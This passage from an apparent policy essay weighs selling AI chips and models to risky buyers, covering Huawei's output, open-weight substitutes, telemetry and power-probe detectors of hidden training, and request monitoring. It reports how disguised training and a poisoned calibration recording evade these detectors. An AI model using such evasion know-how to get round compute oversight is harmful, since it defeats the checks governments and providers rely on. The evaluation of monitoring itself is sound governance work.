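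The usual alternative to American chips is Huawei's Ascend line. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, estimated that Huawei would make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, compared with about 6 million for Nvidia. They estimated that Huawei's best chip that year, the Ascend 950, has half the performance of an H100 and a seventh that of a B300. In total, Huawei would produce about 1/25 as much computing power as Nvidia. Somala and Bye expect Huawei to stay about four years behind through 2030, mainly because export controls keep China from buying the machines that make the densest chips.

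Reports conflict on whether Huawei wants foreign customers. The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China's best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026) reported that the company was exploring markets such as Malaysia and Egypt in September. According to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei*, a Russian summary of a report in The Register, Huawei's Eric Xu said the company couldn't meet demand even in China, had no plans to expand abroad for now, and supplied a limited number of foreign customers.

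A security ministry may need only a limited number of chips to transcribe phone calls. The 250 A100s in the transcription estimate equal roughly 160 Ascend 950s, or about 0.01% of Huawei's output for the year. The ministry could probably get that many, and the Whisper transcription model is free. A company would have a much harder time getting 100,000 chips to train a frontier model.

Models have closer substitutes. In April 2026, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI (2026), estimated that the open-weight DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the frontier. CAISI (2026) later judged Z.ai's GLM-5.2 probably the most capable open-weight model at its release, though still behind the leading American models. After Moonshot announced Kimi K3 in July, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that K3 had passed Anthropic's Opus 4.8 in the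 text ranking on Arena, where users vote on models' answers, at 40% lower cost. Moonshot planned to release the weights on July 27, which would let governments run the model on their own machines.

However, the British and American governments' *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) placed K3 significantly below the newest frontier models on hacking tasks. Both findings can be right, because writing an answer that people like and writing a working exploit are different skills. A screener should compare substitutes on the ability that worries them. For summarizing intercepted messages, the open models are probably good enough already.

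People who favor refusing argue that delay and scale matter even if the buyer eventually gets the capability. Eight months is long enough for the members of Project Glasswing to repair a lot of software. A state that can run K3 on a few hundred chips still can't train its successor or run a hundred thousand copies. The argument is convincing for hacking and military work, where the advantage comes mostly from being ahead. It is less convincing for repression, because a security service eight months behind its American counterparts is almost as dangerous to the people in its prisons.

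Substitutes make the decision to sell or refuse matter less, but they don't change which choice is right. Supporters of selling sometimes argue otherwise, on the grounds that the buyer will get the product elsewhere anyway. Suppose a refused buyer gets an equally good product after eight months, and the chips would have lasted 48. Refusal then prevents only a sixth of the harm, but wrongly refusing an honest buyer also loses only a sixth of the benefit. In the rule for weighing harm against benefit, H and B shrink by the same proportion, so the highest acceptable risk stays at 25%.

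One reason to sell is that the seller keeps the revenue, if that counts, and another is that it can't monitor a buyer who goes elsewhere. Refusing to sell can also lead to better substitutes. ServerNews reports that while Nvidia waited for permission to sell its H200 in China, officials there pushed companies toward domestic chips, and that by Huawei's figures, its Ascend chips now outsell Nvidia's in the country.

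### Judging the workload instead of the customer

If customers are hard to assess, a provider could look at the computing work they run. The distinction researchers have studied most is between training a model and running a finished one (inference). A provider can often tell the two apart without seeing any code or data.

Some signs that distinguish training from inference appear in network traffic, and Heim and Egan listed several in an appendix to their 2023 comment. During training, a large block of chips exchanges data internally in a regular rhythm, with little traffic in or out. Inference sends a steady stream of small answers to many internet addresses, and this traffic falls at night, when users sleep.

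Training and inference also produce different activity in the chip. Inference runs data through the model once, in a forward pass. Training adds a backward pass, which calculates how to adjust each parameter and takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass, and then an update that writes the new values to memory. The update is mostly memory traffic, so the chip's power draw dips briefly each time. Someone hiding a training run can blur this pattern but still has to perform these steps.

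Three studies from 2026 tested how well this works:

- Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, used nine readings that Nvidia chips report about themselves once a second, such as power, temperature and memory use. Over 1,404 runs on nine types of chip, their classifier separated training from other work with 98.2% accuracy.
- Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current probe around the power cable of one Nvidia H200. From five-second recordings, their classifier sorted training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, on models it had not seen before.
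- Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, used the same kind of probe but recorded only the work that the operator had declared, and raised an alarm at anything that looked different. The check flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained training, disguised or not.

The first two methods have the most trouble with disguised training. Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier, trained on other disguises, detected at least 99% of the training under three disguises that were new to it, but only 48–88% under a fourth. In that one, the operator trained only a small add-on to the model and hid the updates among ordinary inference. Adding a rule that looks for the power dip raised the figure to at least 98%. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier detected 43–87% of the hardest new disguises, whose designers had studied an earlier version of it. However, Gargiulo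 and Kulp's four disguises reduced the operator's training speed by 28–69%. Disguised training was also easier to detect when it ran across several chips, and the runs that matter most use thousands.

Kimpson's method comes closest to solving the problem of declarations because it lets an inspector test one. But it depends on an honest calibration recording. An operator who secretly trained during about 90 seconds of a 28-minute calibration could raise the alarm threshold so high that the check missed one kind of hidden training completely. The check still caught undisguised training and raised no alarm on declared work, so an inspector testing it with an obvious example would have thought it was working. Kimpson also used only one chip and a small model, and did not test an operator who adjusts the disguise to evade the detector.

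False alarms are a bigger obstacle in a real data center than in tests. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier wrongly flagged about 3% of the work that wasn't training. If 100 of a provider's 10,000 chips were secretly training, it would flag about 99 of them, along with some 300 that weren't. Kimpson's monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. At that rate, 1,000 chips would produce more than 2,700 false alarms a day. One alarm is very little to base a rate on, though, and a provider could wait for several before acting.

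The readings also have to be trustworthy. A cloud provider controls its own machines, so a tenant can't easily forge the readings, but a state that owns its data center can. The first method would therefore need tamper-proof chips, and the other two would need an outsider's probe on the cable, which a government that turns away inspectors won't allow.

Even a perfect detector of training would miss most of the uses that raise concerns about repression, because they rely on inference. Rahman and Tajdari's inference runs included Whisper, the program from the transcription estimate, and their classifier was meant to put it in the same category as a chatbot. Transcribing wiretaps involves the same computation as transcribing a bank's customer calls. Distinguishing kinds of inference is harder than detecting training. Rahman and Tajdari cite figures for WAVE, an earlier system that identified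 families of inference work with 87–93% accuracy but added 1,200–5,300% to the running time, so a one-hour job would take at least 13 hours. A version that added less running time would help providers apply the November 2026 rule's exemption for recommender systems.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) argues that the line between training and inference could also stop being a reliable boundary, because models now gain ability from longer computation while answering and from small adjustments after training. A rule that covered only large training runs would miss both.

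### Monitoring what customers do with a model

The developer of a closed model can go further by reading the requests, as OpenAI did when it caught the user who wanted to track Uyghurs. This monitoring applies equally to new companies with no record, established companies and respectable ministries.

Screening by expected use works well when the request reveals the purpose, but some requests do not. Someone who asks for summaries of 400 transcripts could work for a court, a call center or an intelligence agency. To find out, the developer would have to read the transcripts, which the people in them never agreed to. If the transcripts are of wiretaps, the developer would be reading the private calls of the people it hopes to protect. Microsoft's reviewers refused to look at their customer's content even when investigating a specific allegation, and confidential computing prevents the provider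 from looking at all.

A partial solution is to have software read the requests and report only a count of flags for each customer. Suppose, for illustration, that a classifier flags 60% of surveillance requests and 1% of ordinary ones. That is too inaccurate to judge any single request, but among customers who each send 10,000 requests, an ordinary one gets about 100 flags, while one whose work is half surveillance gets about 3,050. The developer can tell the two apart without anyone reading the requests. It still has to find out why the count is high, because a human rights group that archives testimony about wiretapping would also get many flags. Asking the customer is a sensible start, though the developer would again be relying on a declared purpose. A customer who spreads the work over many accounts would also look smaller than it is.

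Methods that don't read the content also raise privacy questions. Gargiulo and Kulp point to research that recovered a model's design from a chip's physical signals, and to attacks that reconstructed users' text from traces of which parts of a model were active. A less scrupulous inspector might use a probe meant to detect hidden training to extract the same kinds of information. Coarser measurements reduce this risk, and their results suggest that such measurements could still be useful. They sampled the current 10 million times a second, and the classifier did almost as well with 1/256 as many samples.

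Customers could also choose between the two kinds of check. Suppose, in the earlier formula for remaining harm, that the harm is three times the benefit, and that the provider acts on 90% of the misuse it notices and prevents half the harm when it does. If it notices only 10% of misuse, it can accept a customer with up to about a 26% chance of misuse. If monitoring raises the share it notices to 80%, the limit rises to about 34%. A police ministry that the provider put at 30% could then accept monitoring or go without the service. But governments and very large companies are best placed to insist on privacy, and a provider that wants the contract will be tempted to lower its estimate of the risk instead of requiring monitoring.
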